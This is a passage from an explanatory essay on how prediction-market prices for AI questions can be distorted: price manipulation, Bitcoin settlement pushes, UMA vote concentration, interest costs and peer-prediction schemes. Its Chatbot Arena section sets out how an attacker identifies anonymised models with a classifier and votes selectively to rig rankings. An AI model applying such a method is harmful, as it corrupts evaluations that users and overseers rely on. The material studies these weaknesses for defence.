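Earlier research mostly found that the effects of manipulation fade quickly. In an experiment published in 1998, the economist Colin Camerer placed large random bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, the effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied attempts to manipulate American election markets in the early twentieth century, when politicians sometimes bet on themselves to look more popular. They also placed 15 bets on two linked Iowa Electronic Markets contracts on the 2000 election. They found that prices soon returned to their earlier levels.

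Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can make prices more accurate. Suppose an event has a 30% chance and a manipulator pushes the price of a YES share to 40 cents. A NO share then costs 60 cents but is worth 70 on average, so anyone who knows the true chance can expect to profit at the manipulator's expense. Informed traders who expect such opportunities have more reason to study the subject, which may make the price more accurate than it would have been without the manipulator. In a laboratory experiment that Hanson and Oprea ran with David Porter, other traders anticipated the manipulators' bias and adjusted for it.

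These results conflict less with Rasooly and Rozzi's than they seem to. Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on there being someone who can find out the true chance and stands to gain enough to make the effort. A large election market has many such people, while a Manifold question with 27 traders, the average in the experiment, may have none.

Manipulated odds are easy to correct at the racetrack, because bettors see similar races every week and probably agree on roughly what the odds should be. Camerer also withdrew the bets, whereas Rasooly and Rozzi left theirs in place. Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by 5 points, which kept them believable, while a jump from 5% to 90% would look like a mistake or a prank.

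The older field studies were also too small to detect slow effects. Rasooly and Rozzi estimated the 30-day gap from 556 bets, with a standard error (typical margin of error) of 0.9 points. With 15 bets on similarly volatile prices, the standard error would have been about 5.5 points, too large to detect a gap of 6.9 points. Another problem with the historical cases is that nobody knows how prices would have moved without the manipulator.

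*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) adds that much of the evidence for accurate prices comes from exchanges that capped each trader's stake, such as the Iowa markets and PredictIt, where the limits were at most a few thousand dollars. A cap stops one rich person from keeping a price wrong for weeks. Polymarket's largest traders have no comparable limit, so the older record is weaker evidence that Polymarket's prices are accurate.

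### What a push costs on Polymarket

*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) used 173.7 million trades to estimate how much money usually accompanies a price change. The median for a 5-point move was $21,773 overall, $8,144 for technology contracts and $110,183 for sports contracts. In the least prominent fifth of contracts, it was $5,171.

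These figures describe ordinary trading, so they are only a rough guide to what a manipulator would spend. They also cover only the 43% of outcome shares where Ibrahim and Zaki could detect a link between money and price. This tends to exclude contracts with very few trades, some of which may be much cheaper to move.

A manipulator loses less than they spend, because they end up owning shares. Suppose a manipulator spends $8,144 to move a technology contract from 10 cents to 15, buying about 65,000 shares at an average price of 12.5 cents. If the true chance is 10%, those shares are worth about $6,500 on average, so the manipulator's average loss is about $1,600. A manipulator who can sell some of the shares before the price falls back may lose less.

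Ibrahim and Zaki also found that the press cited only 0.55% of sharp moves in the least prominent contracts within a week, compared with 6.93% in the most prominent. Dividing the cost of a move by the chance of a citation gives $0.7–1.0 million per citation at every level of prominence. They conclude that the danger comes mainly from prominent contracts and rich manipulators.

This is reassuring about newspapers, but less so about AI forecasting, because a researcher looking for a contract on one laboratory's board will find it no matter how obscure it is.

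### Changing the event

A person who controls an event can make money from a contract without misleading anyone about the price. Suppose a manager can make a contract pay out by bringing a launch forward two days. If other traders offer 10,000 YES shares at 20 cents, the manager can spend $2,000 and collect $10,000, a profit of $8,000. If they offer only 200 shares, the most the manager can make is $160. In a thin market, it therefore takes little money to move the price, but there is also little reward for changing the event.

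Delays are often easier to cause than launches, because one tester or lawyer can hold up a release that needs many people's approval. A launch contract that trades at 80 cents a few days before its deadline is an obvious target, since NO costs only 20 cents. Polymarket's ban on such bets works only if someone links the account to the person who caused the delay.

The best-measured case involves a contract that Polymarket launched on 12 February 2026, which paid out if Bitcoin's price rose over a five-minute window. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found that people who held the contract apparently traded Bitcoin itself in the last seconds to push its price high enough for the contract to pay out.

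After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on the exchange Binance jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The jump was about 3.9 times as large when the two sides of the contract were priced nearly even, which is when a small push is most likely to change the result. In those windows, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas real news would have had a more lasting effect.

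Dai and colleagues then looked at the 10% of windows with the most unusual final trading. When a late push went against a side priced at 90 cents or more, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. They identified 821 wallets, out of about 243,000, that made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows and broke even elsewhere.

Hedging, which might also lead a trader to buy Bitcoin, is a poor explanation for pushes against a side that had almost won, because little risk remained to hedge. The wallet figures are weaker evidence because Dai and colleagues chose the wallets for their profits in the suspicious windows, and some of the owners were probably just lucky.

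Stronger evidence came after Polymarket changed how it settled the contract. In August it began using an average price, which from 14 August covered the last 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds could move the settlement price by only a sixth as much. The unusual trading on Binance then largely disappeared. A group of 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in the 79 days after. Luck running out could explain some of that fall in profits, but not the drop in unusual trading.

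AI contracts that depend on a number at a single moment, such as Chatbot Arena's ranking at noon, have the same weakness.

### Gaming Chatbot Arena

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows how an attacker can vote for a chosen model on Chatbot Arena, even though the site hides models' names to prevent this. The attacker asks many models the same questions, then trains a simple program to recognise each one from the words it uses. With well-chosen questions, the program could identify most models with over 95% accuracy. The attacker then votes for the chosen model whenever it appears, and otherwise doesn't vote.

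In an offline simulation using 1.7 million past votes, it took 696 votes to move the second-ranked model to first place and 3,127 to move the fifth-ranked model there. The attacker would have to submit far more questions than votes, about 45,000 and 206,000, because the target model doesn't appear in most comparisons.

With no defences, an attacker's main expense would be about $440 to build the recognition program. Chatbot Arena already had bot detection and limits on how often people could vote, and was adding logins and other checks. If it also discounted repeated questions, each new question would cost an attacker about $2.20 to prepare. Preparing the questions for the move from second to first would cost about $1,500 if only the votes need new ones, or $99,000 if every attempt does. As of January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate the rankings this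 way.

Later research suggests that the weakness remains. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found it difficult to completely remove the effect of rigged votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026), strategic voting moved models up by as many as 20 places. That took up to 10,000 votes, about a tenth of all the votes in the data, and models in second to fourth place were harder to move than those further down. This is somewhat reassuring for contracts on the top-ranked model. But the result of a close race can change without any coordinated voting. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing a few votes can be enough to change the top rankings.

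Companies can also improve their scores without rigging votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits partly from luck. When Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, one copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. In their simulation, choosing the best of 20 variants added about 50 points.

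The researchers disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. The experiment with identical models is still hard to dispute. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so chance would produce the 17-point difference between the identical models' scores, and a company that can choose between such scores can keep the higher one.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that this bias vanishes rapidly as new votes arrive. New votes should correct a score inflated by luck, but a model tuned to please the voters will keep winning their votes. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

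The site, now called Arena, still allows companies to test several variants. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated April 2026), treats any score that includes pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also requires a model that appears on the leaderboard before its release to be identical to the one the company later publishes. These rules deal with much of the problem over a few months. A contract that settles days after a launch could still pay out on a lucky preliminary score unless its rules exclude such scores.

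The same rankings settle contracts of very different sizes. The June 2026 contract on the best model drew $5 million. Struct's *will zai have a 1 ai model by december 31 2026* shows one on the Chinese company Z.ai with seven traders and $85 of trading, and Struct's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* shows a group of contracts with 378 traders and $89,000. Someone who rigged 700 votes to win the large contract, or to advertise a model, could also change the result of the small one, even though nobody would rig that many votes just to win $85.

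### Votes by people who have bet

UMA token-holders still decide Polymarket's disputes, as *Whether Is Not When* (2026) describes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* explains that this is supposed to be safe because buying enough tokens to control a vote should cost more than anyone could gain from a false result.

A small number of wallets already hold enough UMA tokens to decide a vote if they act together. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets, found that the five largest wallets held 45.6% of the votes and the largest 13 held more than 65%, the share an answer needs to pass. The five largest could also block any answer, because the other voters held only 54.4%. One person may own several of the wallets, which would make the concentration worse.

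The 0.1% penalty for voting for a losing answer can be small compared with the winnings from a bet. Suppose someone has staked a million tokens, worth a dollar each, and bought 100,000 YES shares at 5 cents. If they vote for a false YES and it wins, they make a profit of $95,000 and the honest voters pay the penalty. If it loses, they lose the $5,000 they paid for the shares and pay a $1,000 penalty.

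*SoK* points out that other voters might be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders visibly back a false answer early. Hidden voting helps, but holders can still announce their position on Discord.

The best-known case is Polymarket's contract "Ukraine agrees to Trump mineral deal before April?". In March 2025 UMA's voters resolved it YES, although Ukraine and the United States didn't sign a minerals agreement until 30 April. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a report by The Block that Polymarket called the episode an "unprecedented" governance attack by a large token-holder.

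A voter might have had an honest reason to choose YES, since a government can agree to terms before it signs them. But a trader who had correctly predicted that nobody would sign by the end of March lost money whatever the motive.

Unclear wording gives voters with a stake in the outcome an excuse to vote in their own interest. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* also cites Wired's coverage of traders' anger in July 2025 over a contract about Volodymyr Zelensky's clothing. Everyone could see the photographs, but traders disagreed about whether his outfit counted as a suit. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) mentions a contract on the 2024 World Blitz Championship in chess, where two players were champions but only one answer could win. AI contracts that depend on whether a model counts as "released" or "generally intelligent" give voters similar excuses.

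Wen and colleagues warn that a small group of token-holders could influence outcomes if votes are concentrated or few people take part. Still, their best language model agreed with most final rulings, which suggests that such groups don't control most votes. Polymarket's whitelist of proposers keeps some bad proposals from reaching a vote, but it doesn't change who votes.

As with ambiguous rules, even a small risk of a false ruling can account for much of a low price. Cheap shares also give a dishonest voter the highest return, since a share bought for 3 cents pays a dollar if the false ruling succeeds.

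Kalshi decides outcomes itself, so nobody can buy votes there. The risk on Manifold is that the person who resolves a question may have bet on it.

### Signs in the trading record

Each kind of manipulation leaves traces, but honest trading can leave the same ones.

| Target | What to look for | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Price | A burst of buying on one side with no news, while the same question elsewhere hardly moves | An informed trader, or too few offers |
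| Event | A large bet shortly before somebody acts, or odd activity in the source near the deadline that soon reverses | Inside knowledge without control, or real late news |
| Resolution | A price that heads towards a dollar or zero during a dispute although the facts haven't changed | Traders correctly guessing how voters will read unclear rules |

Bursts of buying are very common. Ibrahim and Zaki found 44,976 price moves of at least 5 points with heavy trading in one direction across 9,590 markets in two years, or nearly five per market. They don't treat any of these moves as proof of manipulation. A burst is more suspicious if the question also trades on another platform and the price there doesn't move, but this comparison means little unless both platforms use the same rules.

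Whether a price change reverses is a poor test for manipulation. A change that reverses within an hour may have been an honest trader's mistake, and the changes Rasooly and Rozzi made deliberately mostly hadn't reversed after a month.

Event manipulation is the hardest kind to recognise from trades alone. A manager who brings a launch forward to win a bet leaves almost the same trading record as an employee who only heard the date. When a contract depends on a leaderboard, the votes are more useful evidence than the trades. If many new accounts suddenly voted for one model and stopped when the contract closed, it would be hard to find an innocent explanation. An outsider would need Arena's help to see this pattern, because the site publishes only part of its data.

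Resolution votes swayed by bettors are easier to investigate on Polymarket, where both trades and votes are recorded on public blockchains. Anyone can check whether a wallet that voted YES also held YES shares. Finding no overlap is only weak evidence that voters had no stake in the outcome, since a careful voter would bet from a different wallet.

### The cheapest target on a thin AI contract

Suppose a contract on whether a laboratory's board will remove its chief executive trades at 10 cents, with $3,000 bet in total. The price is by far the cheapest target, because raising it to 14 cents might cost about as much as Rasooly and Rozzi's average bet of $15.72. No director would remove a chief executive for a share of $3,000. A large UMA holder could try to force a false YES resolution, but would need other voters' support and could win only what the other side had staked.

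The exceptions are events that one person can easily cause, such as a version name appearing on a website or a waiting list opening a day early. For those contracts, even a few hundred dollars might tempt someone.

A reader who suspects that someone has pushed the price of a thinly traded contract can use the price from just before the last large one-sided trade, unless real news arrived at the same time. Averaging the past week's prices helps if the push lasted an hour, but much less if it came eight days ago, because Rasooly and Rozzi's figures suggest that about three quarters of the price change would still remain.

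## Questions that are settled late, by opinion or never

Even if nobody manipulates a price, it can stay wrong for years when the traders who could correct it would have to wait that long for their money. Suppose a contract on an impossible event ends in two years, and YES trades at 3 cents. A trader who knows the event can't happen can buy NO for 97 cents and collect a dollar at the end, a certain profit of about 1.5% a year. But if cash earns 4% a year, the same 97 cents would grow to 104.9 cents in a savings account, so the trader earns more by not correcting the price.

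Buying NO beats the savings account only if NO costs less than 92.5 cents (1 ÷ 1.04²). YES could therefore rise to 7.5 cents before anyone had a reason to buy NO and hold it to the end.

Waiting also makes prices a less precise guide to the chances of events that might happen. A trader who thinks an event has a 30% chance would pay at most 27.7 cents for YES and 64.7 cents for NO, so they wouldn't trade at any YES price between 27.7 and 35.3 cents. In general, if *p* is the YES price in dollars and *G* is what a dollar of savings would grow to by the end of the contract, traders have no reason to act when their estimate of the chance is between 1 − (1 − *p*) × *G* and *p* × *G*. The table assumes 4% interest and no fees.

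| Time to payout | Highest YES price not worth correcting for an impossible event | Chances consistent with a price of 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3 cents | 9.7% to 10.0% |
| 1 year | 3.8 cents | 6.4% to 10.4% |
| 2 years | 7.5 cents | 2.7% to 10.8% |
| 4 years | 14.5 cents | 0% to 11.7% |
| 10 years | 32.4 cents | 0% to 14.8% |

A contract on whether a company will announce artificial general intelligence by the end of 2030 has about four years to run. A price of 20 cents would be consistent with any probability from 6% to 23%, a range that is mostly below the price. At 80 cents, the range would be mostly above the price. This is probably part of the reason Le found long-dated prices too close to 50 cents.

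### Paying traders to wait

An exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and positions to customers whose balance averages at least $250. In the two-year example, a NO share bought for 97 cents would return about 106.9 cents, including the 3-cent profit and about 6.9 cents in interest. That is more than the savings account would return, and the highest price not worth correcting falls from 7.5 cents to about 1 cent. But Kalshi can change the rate at any time. The rate was 4.05% when Kalshi introduced the scheme in *Great deal. Bad graphic design*.

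Polymarket pays a 4% "Holding Reward" only on contracts it selects. In March 2026 its list had 13 entries, covering elections, national leaders and a ceasefire in Ukraine, but not AI. So a 5-cent price on a 2028 presidential candidate was better evidence than a 5-cent price on an AI contract with the same deadline.

### Three cents on the Second Coming

In 2025 Polymarket listed a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. Traders bet over $100,000 in three days, and the price levelled off at 3 cents. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* (2025), a post on LessWrong, calculates that someone could have won over $13,000 by betting on NO. But pushing the price down to 1 cent would have taken more than $1 million, and would have earned about 1% at the end of the year.

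This explains why few people bet against the return, but not why anyone bet on it. The post's theory is that YES buyers expected to resell. A NO holder who paid 97 cents might later see a much better bet elsewhere and accept 95 cents to get the cash. The YES holder, who paid 3 cents, can then sell for 5.

Something similar had happened during the 2024 US election. In late October, Kamala Harris traded at about 0.3 cents in safe Republican states such as Kentucky. On election day her price there rose to about 1.5 cents, which the post attributes to NO holders selling to raise cash for other election bets. YES buyers who sold then made five times their money, even though Harris had almost no chance of winning those states.

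Commenters under *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* offered other explanations. Polymarket rewards people who post offers, but for very cheap contracts they must post on both sides to qualify, so some YES offers may exist only to earn the reward. Some buyers may fear or hope for a false resolution, and others may be believers. The post's author thought the last two unlikely, but nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes.

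Waiting can't explain the whole price either. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports a 5.5% annual return for people who bet on NO, though Parry's *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?* (2026) specifies that they had to buy at the spring peak. Treasury bills paid about 4%. The extra 1.5 points look like compensation for the risks of a crypto platform, including a false ruling. The cost of waiting also shrinks as the deadline approaches. If NO still cost 97 cents with a month to go, it would pay 3.1% in that month, or about 44% a year, and the wait would hardly explain why traders didn't buy it.

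The version for 2026 has drawn more than $70 million in trades, yet YES spent most of the year between 1 and 4 cents, so even heavy trading doesn't bring such a price to zero. The LessWrong post suggests using this contract to test how efficient a market is, since everyone knows where the price should be. The contract is also a useful baseline for AI questions. If a contract on an AI disaster trades at 3 cents on the same platform, with the same deadline and no holding reward, that price is hardly evidence of any risk.

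### Contracts that pay out after a catastrophe

Nobody would be left to collect on a YES share in a contract on human extinction. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes the same problem in a firm that may go bankrupt next quarter. An adviser whom the firm will pay only after the quarter ends can expect a reward for accuracy only if the firm survives, so the adviser does best by reporting a zero chance of bankruptcy. Lehmann adds that a reward after a global catastrophe would do little to motivate experts on such catastrophes.

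The effect on a price depends on how bad the event is. Let *q* be a trader's estimate of the chance, and let *v* be the value of a dollar to them after the event, compared with a dollar if it doesn't happen. Ignoring interest, the most they should pay for YES is

*qv* ÷ (*qv* + 1 − *q*)

For a trader who sees a 20% chance, this gives:

| Value of a dollar after the event | Most the trader should pay for YES |
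|---|---|
| 0 (extinction) | 0 cents |
| 0.1 | 2.4 cents |
| 0.5 | 11 cents |
| 1 | 20 cents |
| 2 | 33 cents |

In the extinction case, a trader who puts the chance at 1% and one who puts it at 50% would both prefer NO to YES, so a price of 1 cent isn't evidence that the risk is low.

The last row covers milder events. Someone who would lose their job in an AI accident might need each dollar more afterwards, and so buy YES as insurance. One of the LessWrong commenters argues that both sides can be rational when a small investor pays 3.5 cents to insure against a 3% risk. A contract on "AI catastrophe" could therefore be too cheap or too expensive, depending on which catastrophe traders have in mind.

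One proposed fix for bets on human extinction is to pay the pessimist first. An optimist hands over $100 today, and the pessimist repays a larger sum in five years if people are still around. At 4% interest, $100 would otherwise grow to about $122. A pessimist who sees a 20% chance of extinction should agree to repay up to $152, and an optimist who sees a 1% chance should want at least $123, so both should accept any repayment between those amounts.

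The optimist also has to worry about ordinary default. If there is a 15% chance that the pessimist will be broke or unreachable in five years, the optimist needs $145. At 20%, the optimist needs $154, and there is no deal. The pessimist could deposit the repayment with a third party, but then they couldn't spend the money before the end of the world, which was the reason for paying them first.

An organisation that wants a forecast could instead pay for it unconditionally. As Lehmann points out, the forecaster then has no financial reason to make an effort. Designers have also proposed paying forecasters according to one another's answers, which the next section covers.

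Loans can help traders whose money is tied up until a market settles, but they don't solve the problem with markets on human extinction. A bank could lend against NO shares on the Second Coming, which are almost sure to pay a dollar each, but no bank would lend against YES shares on extinction, because they pay only if humanity dies out, when nobody could collect.

Some commenters suggested holding traders' stakes in Treasury bills or a stock fund, so that the money would grow until the question was settled. For AI questions, the choice of fund would affect the price. If artificial general intelligence would double the value of a stock fund, a contract bought and paid out in shares of that fund has a *v* of about 2. Traders who think artificial general intelligence has a 20% chance of arriving would then pay up to 33% of a fund share for YES.

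The most practical repair is a shorter-term proxy, such as a contract on whether an AI accident will cause $1 billion of damage next year. Traders can collect on that contract, but its price gives only an estimate of the chance of the accident. Someone still has to estimate the chance of a later catastrophe if the accident happens and if it doesn't, and both are probably harder to estimate. Suppose the contract trades at 10 cents, and a reader guesses that those chances are 5% and 0.5%. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.95% (0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 0.5%). If the first guess were 2%, the overall chance would be 0.65%, and if it were 20%, the overall chance would be 2.45%.

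### When traders predict a poll or one another

Exchanges can also settle questions without any fact. If a contract pays when most people in a poll agree with a statement, its price forecasts the poll. Suppose 60% of respondents have agreed in every recent survey. The contract might trade at 95 cents, even if all the traders think the statement is false. (A Manifold market on Sam Altman and AI risk, covered later, used a poll.)

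A contract that settles at its own closing price doesn't use even a poll. If it trades at 70 cents, a trader with proof that the answer is NO can buy NO shares at 30 cents. An ordinary contract would pay a dollar per share. This one pays 30 cents if everyone else keeps trading at 70, so the trader gains nothing. The trader profits from the proof only if other people believe it before the close.

If everybody expects a market to close at 70 cents, nobody gains by betting on a different price. The same is true of 20 or 45 cents. The price can therefore stay still for months without any trader having a reason to think it matches the truth.

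John Maynard Keynes compared this kind of market to a newspaper contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose. Astral Codex Ten applies the comparison to UMA's votes, where the obvious choice is usually the correct one. When no ruling will follow, a contract's price depends much less on the facts.

Manifold has hosted a market on whether the US government had ruled that COVID-19 most likely came from a laboratory leak, but the market "does not resolve". Traders are instructed to buy YES if they think more people will agree in future, and to sell whenever they want to take a profit. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Did COVID-19 originate in a lab in Wuhan, China?* also never resolves. Its forecasts serve as the "ground truth" for a sister question, which is therefore scored against another group's opinion.

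A contract that pays on another market's price can distort that market too. In early February 2026, Polymarket opened a contract on whether the price in its Second Coming market would be above 5% on 17 February. *When Derivatives Distort The Odds On Polymarket, Fake News Follows* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that the price in the main market rose from about 2.5 cents to a peak of 4.7 cents. Buyers had an incentive to push that price up so they could collect on the second contract. The second contract drew over $665,000 in trades and resolved NO. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* (2026) quotes a trader who called it a bet on whether there would be successful manipulation.

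Rajiv Sethi, an economist at Barnard College, wrote that these traders were "trying to out-think each other". Edelstein also retells Sethi's account of a similar case from September 2024, when a Polymarket contract paid out according to which presidential candidate had the higher price for most of a three-hour window. Harris was at about 47 cents and Trump at 51. A group of traders bought Harris heavily to put her ahead, and one of them bet about $2.5 million.

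Metaculus' *Will the Manifold market "Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?" be higher* (2025) asked whether the price of a market with no foreseeable end would be above 68% or below 28% for most of the last week of the year. The question drew 847 forecasters, and Metaculus annulled it.

### Manifold's market on the origin of COVID-19

Manifold's *Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?* is one of the best examples of a market to be settled by one person's judgement. It had about 2,200 traders and 4.7 million mana of trading by April 2026. Its creator, Isaac King, will resolve it only after becoming at least 98% confident in one answer, and only if no important evidence is likely to appear soon. King promises to consult other users first and not to bet. If King never becomes that confident, the market stays open indefinitely, though Manifold lends traders their mana back after a few months.

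The definition is broad enough to include a deliberate release or the escape of a natural virus that researchers had collected, but it excludes a case where a researcher caught the virus while sampling in the wild.

One trader commented, accurately, that "we're betting on whether Isaac will eventually hit 98% confidence". A market that stays open never pays out, so the price should roughly match the probability that King chooses YES, given that King ever chooses.

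A side market allows a rough check on the main market's price. In April 2025, Manifold's *When will we know that COVID-19 came from a laboratory?* showed a 30% chance of a YES resolution by 2080, a 25% chance of a NO and a 45% chance of no answer by then. Those figures imply a 55% chance of YES (30 out of 55) if the question is answered by 2080, close to the main market's 52% that month. The match may be luck, because the side market had only 32 traders, and one of them was about 90% sure that no answer would ever come. The side market also implied only a 25% chance of YES if the answer came before 2030.

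Even a perfect forecast of King's ruling could differ a lot from the chance of a laboratory origin. Suppose everyone thinks that chance is 25%. If the virus did come from a laboratory, a document or witness might settle it 40% of the time. If it came from nature, perhaps King would reach 98% confidence only 20% of the time, because it is hard to rule out every laboratory. There is then a 10% chance of a ruling for a laboratory and a 25% chance of any ruling, so the fair price is 40 cents (0.10 ÷ 0.25). If the 40% and the 20% were swapped, the fair price would be 14 cents. Traders in the comments argue over whether any evidence could disprove a leak, so neither version is far-fetched.

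The price has moved a long way. *High Stakes Bet on CoViD's Origins* recorded it at 72% before a $100,000 debate on the question. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, Rootclaim, a group that had concluded in favour of a laboratory leak, offered to bet that sum against anyone, with an agreed panel of judges to decide the winner. The judges sided with a natural origin. Manifold's chart shows the price falling 13 points when the debate came out in early 2024, and 12 points when Astral Codex Ten published its article.

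Manifold's price was 52% in April 2025 and 46% in late June, when commenters there were discussing a World Health Organization report that left all hypotheses open and cited missing information. The price was down to 27% by February 2026 and 25% in April, with the market still open.

Superforecasters had reached that number two years earlier. *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) reports that a team from the forecasting company Good Judgment gave a laboratory leak 25% and a natural origin 74%. The superforecasters may have been right, with Manifold taking two years to catch up. But both groups could also have read the same arguments, or the traders most confident in a leak could have got bored and left. The post concludes that nobody can tell how well the superforecasters did.

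### What the price can still tell a reader

A price change after news is usually more informative than the price itself. The cost of waiting is almost the same the day before an announcement as the day after, so it has little effect on the change. If a four-year AI contract jumps from 10 to 15 cents within an hour of a laboratory's incident report, traders probably think the report makes a YES resolution more likely, even though neither price gives a precise probability.

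The 13-point drop in the COVID-19 market is decent evidence that the debate made traders find the case for a leak weaker, or at least expect King to find it weaker. The two drops shouldn't count as separate evidence, because the article reviewed a debate that was already public, and the second drop probably came from people who hadn't watched it. If the price was still near 72% before the drops, together they would have taken it to about 47%, close to where it stood a year later. That is mildly encouraging, since a brief overreaction would have faded by then.

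A low price on a long-dated contract can also serve as an upper bound on the event's probability. If YES costs 3 cents and the contract has two years to run, anyone who thinks the chance is above 3.2% has a reason to buy. This works only if winners could spend the money, so it fails for questions about human extinction.

Before attributing a price change to news, a reader should look for a linked contract, like the one that nearly doubled the price of a contract on the Second Coming. It also helps to check other cheap contracts on the same platform. On election day in 2024, prices rose for candidates with almost no chance of winning, in safe states of both parties at once. A shortage of cash explains this much better than news about a single state such as Kentucky.

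## Paying forecasters when the outcome cannot be observed

If a question will never be settled, an organisation can still pay forecasters based on how their answers compare. The simplest way is to pay them for agreeing. In a 2004 computer game by Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish, two strangers saw the same picture and scored points if they typed the same label. Lehmann points out that a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Paying for agreement therefore discourages people from sharing what only they know.

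The same thing could happen in a survey about an AI laboratory. Suppose a research group asks employees whether they saw any sign that managers had hidden a failed safety test. Everyone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that managers hid one. Each employee has a 60% chance of noticing a sign if managers hid a failed test, and a 10% chance of seeing something that looks like a sign if they didn't.

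An employee who saw a sign should now estimate a 60% chance of a hidden test and a 40% chance that a given colleague also saw a sign. An employee who saw nothing should estimate 10% and 15%. If the group pays a dollar for matching a randomly chosen colleague's answer, and colleagues answer honestly, an employee who saw a sign earns an average of 40 cents by reporting it and 60 cents by denying it.

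### Peer prediction

In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published a method that pays people for how well their answers predict a colleague's answer. For example, a research group using it could treat an employee's answer "I saw a sign" as a 40% forecast that the colleague will report one, and "I saw nothing" as a 15% forecast. It could then pay each employee a dollar minus the forecast's Brier score.

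| Employee's answer | Colleague reports a sign | Colleague reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| "I saw a sign" | 64 cents | 84 cents |
| "I saw nothing" | 28 cents | 98 cents |

If colleagues answer honestly, an employee who saw a sign now expects 76 cents for reporting it and 70 cents for denying it. An employee who saw nothing expects 87 cents for saying so and 81 cents for claiming to have seen a sign. Both therefore expect to earn more by telling the truth.

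But if all the employees say they saw nothing, each of them gets 98 cents, and anyone who says otherwise would get only 84. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026), discussed below, is one of many attempts to improve on such payments, but no scheme of this kind can rule out collusion completely. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes another weakness of the 2005 method: it works only if people's own experience helps them predict what their peers saw. The research group also has to know the 20%, 60% and 10% figures to set the payments.

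Lehmann describes a 2014 test by Alice Gao and colleagues, in which online workers played many rounds under a very simple payment scheme of this kind. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, and workers on a flat fee were more honest. The test favoured the flat fee because the repeated rounds made collusion easy and telling the truth took no effort. Still, the result is a bad sign for using such a scheme to survey colleagues who can talk to one another.

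### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a method that doesn't require the organiser to know those figures. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

score = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which is positive when the ratio is above 1, and the average is a geometric mean. The organiser scores the predictions separately for accuracy.

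In the laboratory example, employees who saw a sign predict that 40% of people will report one, and the rest predict 15%. If managers did hide a test, and the survey is large, about 60% of employees will report a sign. The geometric average of the predictions will be 27%, so "I saw a sign" scores ln(0.60 ÷ 0.27), or 0.80. The same formula gives the other scores.

| Answer | Score if managers hid a test | Score if they didn't |
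|---|---|---|
| "I saw a sign" | 0.80 | −0.50 |
| "I saw nothing" | −0.54 | 0.09 |

An employee who saw a sign thinks there is a 60% chance that managers hid a test, and so expects to score 0.28 for answering truthfully and −0.29 for lying. An employee who saw nothing expects to score 0.03 for answering truthfully and −0.37 for lying. The method rewards people for honesty even when they expect to be in the minority, because those who saw a sign expect the others to underestimate how common signs are.

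The truth serum needs multiple-choice answers, so it can't directly collect a probability such as 35%. It also needs many people. Lehmann notes that checking a prediction that one person in 16 will give a particular answer takes at least 16 people. Participants can also collude, as they can in peer prediction.

### Does the truth serum make people honest?

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people which items they recognised on a list of names and terms, a third of which were made up. In the first experiment, with 133 people, a control group claimed to recognise 20% of the fake items, and a group competing for truth-serum prizes claimed 14%. When the researchers also paid 10 cents for each item people claimed to recognise, people claimed 42% of the fake items without the truth serum and 14% with it. In a second experiment,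 which paid 25 cents an item, they claimed 55% without it and 16% with it.

In another of their experiments, people voted on whether everyone in their group should give $4 to an arts agency. Support was 44% when the vote was binding and 76% when it was hypothetical. Adding truth-serum payments to the hypothetical vote brought support down to 47%, close to the real vote, though each group had only about 30 people. An earlier study by Barrage and Lee found a weaker effect. According to Lehmann, support in that study was 40% in real votes, 81% in hypothetical ones and 66% with the truth serum.

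In most of these experiments, the researchers told participants that honest answers would score best, without explaining the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and argues that it tests whether people believe the claim, so any formula might have worked as well. The best evidence for the formula itself comes from a small experiment by Weaver and Prelec, who gave 27 people no explanation but showed them their payments after each answer. The participants claimed to recognize fewer fake items as the survey went on, which suggests they were learning from the payments.

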